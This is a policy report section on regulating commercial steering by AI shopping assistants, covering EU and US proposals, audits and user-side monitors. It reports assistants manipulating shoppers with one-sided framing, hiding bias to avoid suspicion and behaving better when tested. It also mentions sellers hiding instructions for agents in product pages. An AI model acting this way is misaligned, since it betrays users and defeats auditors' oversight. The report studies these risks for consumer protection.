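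This could cover a one-sided sales pitch that contains no false statements. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether a chatbot's wording counts as part of its interface, and when persuasion becomes manipulation. The Commission could also add specific designs to a list of practices that are always unfair. In principle, the list could include attaching warnings only to products that nobody has paid to promote.

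Under Article 26, a shopper who first uses an agent that can make purchases would choose whether to approve every purchase, only some (such as those above a certain price), or none. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes an exception that applies whatever she chooses. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a purchase, or has a conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent must tell her and get her approval. So if she chose to approve none, an agent funded by subscriptions could order headphones without asking, but one that earns a commission on them would still need her approval.

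These interruptions might protect shoppers mainly by making commissions inconvenient for the company. The approval step itself may protect them less, since it is essentially a sponsorship label with a button, and people who see it often may learn to click through without reading. Article 26 also excludes financial services, so it wouldn't cover an agent that buys investment funds. It doesn't seem to cover chatbots that recommend products but can't buy them, like those in most of the shopping experiments.

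The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. The Commission estimates that the whole proposal, including its rules on games and subscriptions, could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) reports this estimate in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, but argues that the measures still leave too much responsibility with users. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open how well the proposal would protect people who use AI agents.

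### Keeping sponsors out of the model's instructions

A company can prevent some steering by never telling the model which companies are paying for ads. The model writes its answer using the user's request and ordinary product information, and a separate program then picks an ad to show beside it. OpenAI needs some arrangement like this to keep its promise that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

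The e-book experiment gives the best evidence that removing instructions to promote sponsored products would help, since putting a sponsored book first had little effect unless the chatbot also had instructions to promote it. The flight tests suggest that withholding a sponsor's identity from a model is safer than asking the model to ignore it, because instructions to put the customer first didn't work reliably.

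Commercial aims can still influence the model in other ways. A company could train it to prefer replies that lead to sales, as the company behind Javo did, without mentioning a sponsor in the model's instructions. Advertisers could supply flattering product descriptions for it to repeat. Separation also doesn't remove biases that nobody paid for, such as the preference for expensive brands that Zac and Gal found in ordinary chatbots.

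The company would lose advertising income. The persuasive e-book chatbot produced about six times as many sponsored choices beyond what chance would produce as the chatbot that only put a sponsored book first. An advertiser that pays for extra sales should therefore be willing to pay far more for persuasion. A company that refuses to sell it may lose out to a competitor that does, which is a reason to prefer a rule for the whole market over voluntary promises.

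### Limiting the tactics

Regulators could instead let assistants promote products but restrict how they do it. For example, an assistant might have to describe every product under the same headings and at similar length, and apply each criticism to all the products it fits. If the sponsored novel is as slow as its rival, the assistant couldn't call only the rival slow. Zac and Gal also suggest limits on steering people towards higher prices. One such limit would require the assistant to show the cheapest product that meets the request beside any pricier one it recommends.

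When the e-book chatbots treated the books more equally to avoid suspicion, they had less influence, but fewer people noticed any bias. Weak limits could therefore make the influence on shoppers smaller but harder to spot. No experiment has yet tested how banning a single tactic, such as disparaging the alternatives, affects sales.

A company could use a second model to check replies before customers see them. In Zac and Gal's research, a neutral model detected manipulative framing with moderate accuracy. That may be good enough to find a pattern across thousands of conversations, but a company that used it to block individual replies would also block some honest criticism that shoppers need, such as a warning that a laptop overheats.

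Limits on persuasion in general would have even greater drawbacks, because chatbots have also talked people out of conspiracy theories and economic misconceptions. Restricting only paid promotion would still allow those uses, but it would also leave most political persuasion unrestricted. In the US, rules about political speech would face stronger constitutional objections than rules about shopping.

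### Auditing instructions and conversations

An auditor can find steering that a shopper couldn't, because the shopper sees only one conversation. An auditor with access to the system can send it the same kinds of request with and without its commercial instructions and compare the recommendations. Suppose an assistant recommends a brand 20% of the time without the instructions and 25% of the time with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need about 1,100 conversations with each version. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 with each. Simulated customers would make this affordable, although they can't show what real people would buy.

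This comparison would miss bias that came from the model's training, since both versions would share it. To detect it, the auditor would have to compare the model with an earlier one or a competitor's. A company might also make its assistant behave better during tests, so the auditor should read a sample of real conversations, with personal details removed. The auditor's own methods need checking too. In the replication of the flight tests, for example, an early error made sponsored recommendations look rare.

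*Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) points out that there is no reliable way yet to get an agent to explain why it did something, and that when several agents interact, it may be impossible to tell which one caused a bad result. Records of which products an agent considered, what they cost and who paid a commission would be easier to verify than the agent's stated reasons.

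Audits also affect how well fines work, because they change a company's chance of being caught. The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover in some cross-border cases. If steering adds profit worth 1% of turnover each year, even the maximum fine would make it unprofitable on average only if regulators had more than a one-in-six chance of catching the company each year.

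Companies would probably pay for audits and pass some of the cost on to customers. Auditors have a reason to be lenient with a company that chooses and pays them. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the auditors and charging companies a fee.

### A duty to act in the user's interest

Lawyers and doctors have a fiduciary duty, meaning they must put their clients' or patients' interests before their own. The legal scholars Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed a similar duty for digital platforms. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, and Goodman traces part of the bill to this idea.

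The bill covers agents that act for people online, for example by shopping. Companies would have to register them with the FTC. An agent couldn't benefit its provider at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. It would also have to record its actions in real time. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), users couldn't waive these duties, and providers couldn't use their data for advertising. The bill is still in committee.

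A duty like this addresses truthful but one-sided advice more directly than any rule in the table. If an agent books a traveller a sponsored flight at twice the price with no benefit to her, it has failed her even if everything it said was true and it disclosed the commission.

Loyalty is harder to define when the choice between products depends on taste rather than price. Goodman notes that people weigh price and quality against status, ethics and looks, so it may be hard to tell whether an agent made an honest mistake or acted out of self-interest. She also cites Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher's concern that an agent trained on someone's past purchases could keep that person's tastes from changing. If people work out what they want partly by choosing, as Slovic argued, there may be no settled preference for the agent to serve. Regulators could more easily enforce a narrower duty that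 bars an agent from considering its provider's income at all.

Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill to strain businesses that rely on targeted advertising and to push them towards subscriptions or flat fees. People who can't afford a subscription would lose the most. A duty of loyalty could still allow some free services, since an ad beside an answer doesn't make the answer disloyal. But the ads would earn less if companies couldn't use people's data to choose them.

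Sellers could also trick a loyal agent, for instance by hiding instructions for it in a product page. The bill doesn't settle who would bear the loss if the agent then bought something the user hadn't authorised. The FTC would have to enforce the bill, and Goodman considers the commission less independent since the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire its commissioners.

### A monitor on the user's side

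All of these safeguards need the company's cooperation or a regulator with access to its systems, but a monitor that belongs to the user needs only the conversation. The AI Watchdog program, whose warnings showed some promise in a small experiment, runs in a web browser. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built it on a freely available model, partly so that it might eventually run on the user's own computer. Users then wouldn't have to send their conversations to another company.

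A monitor that only warns users still relies on them to act on the warnings. It could also check the AI's advice for them, for example by comparing two hotels' prices or working out which fund costs less. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five experiments with 731 people in which explanations of an AI's answers reduced overreliance only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Giving users a finished comparison would therefore probably help them more than another warning.

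The monitor has no access to the chatbot's instructions, so it can't distinguish paid criticism of a product from honest criticism. It could also produce far too many warnings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a test called DarkBench, which found manipulative patterns in about half of conversations across 14 models. People would probably get used to the warnings, although changing how the warnings look can slow this down.

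Monitors can steer people too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research on live fact-checking in which mistaken monitors led people away from accurate information. A monitor's developer could also steer users deliberately, by having it warn about some shops more often than others. Users would find this as hard to detect as bias in the assistant, so monitors would need audits as well.

A shop might try to block such software. In August 2026, a US appeals court overturned a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent made by Perplexity. The court held that, on the evidence before it, the user directing the agent was the one accessing Amazon's systems under US computer-fraud law. The same reasoning might help people who bring their own monitor, although the case concerned a shopping agent. The AI AGENT Act would require platforms with at least 50 million US users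 to give registered independent agents access.

Users could pay for a monitor that checks their AI assistants, or a consumer organisation or browser company could provide one. A free monitor that earned commissions from shops would have the same conflict of interest as the assistants.
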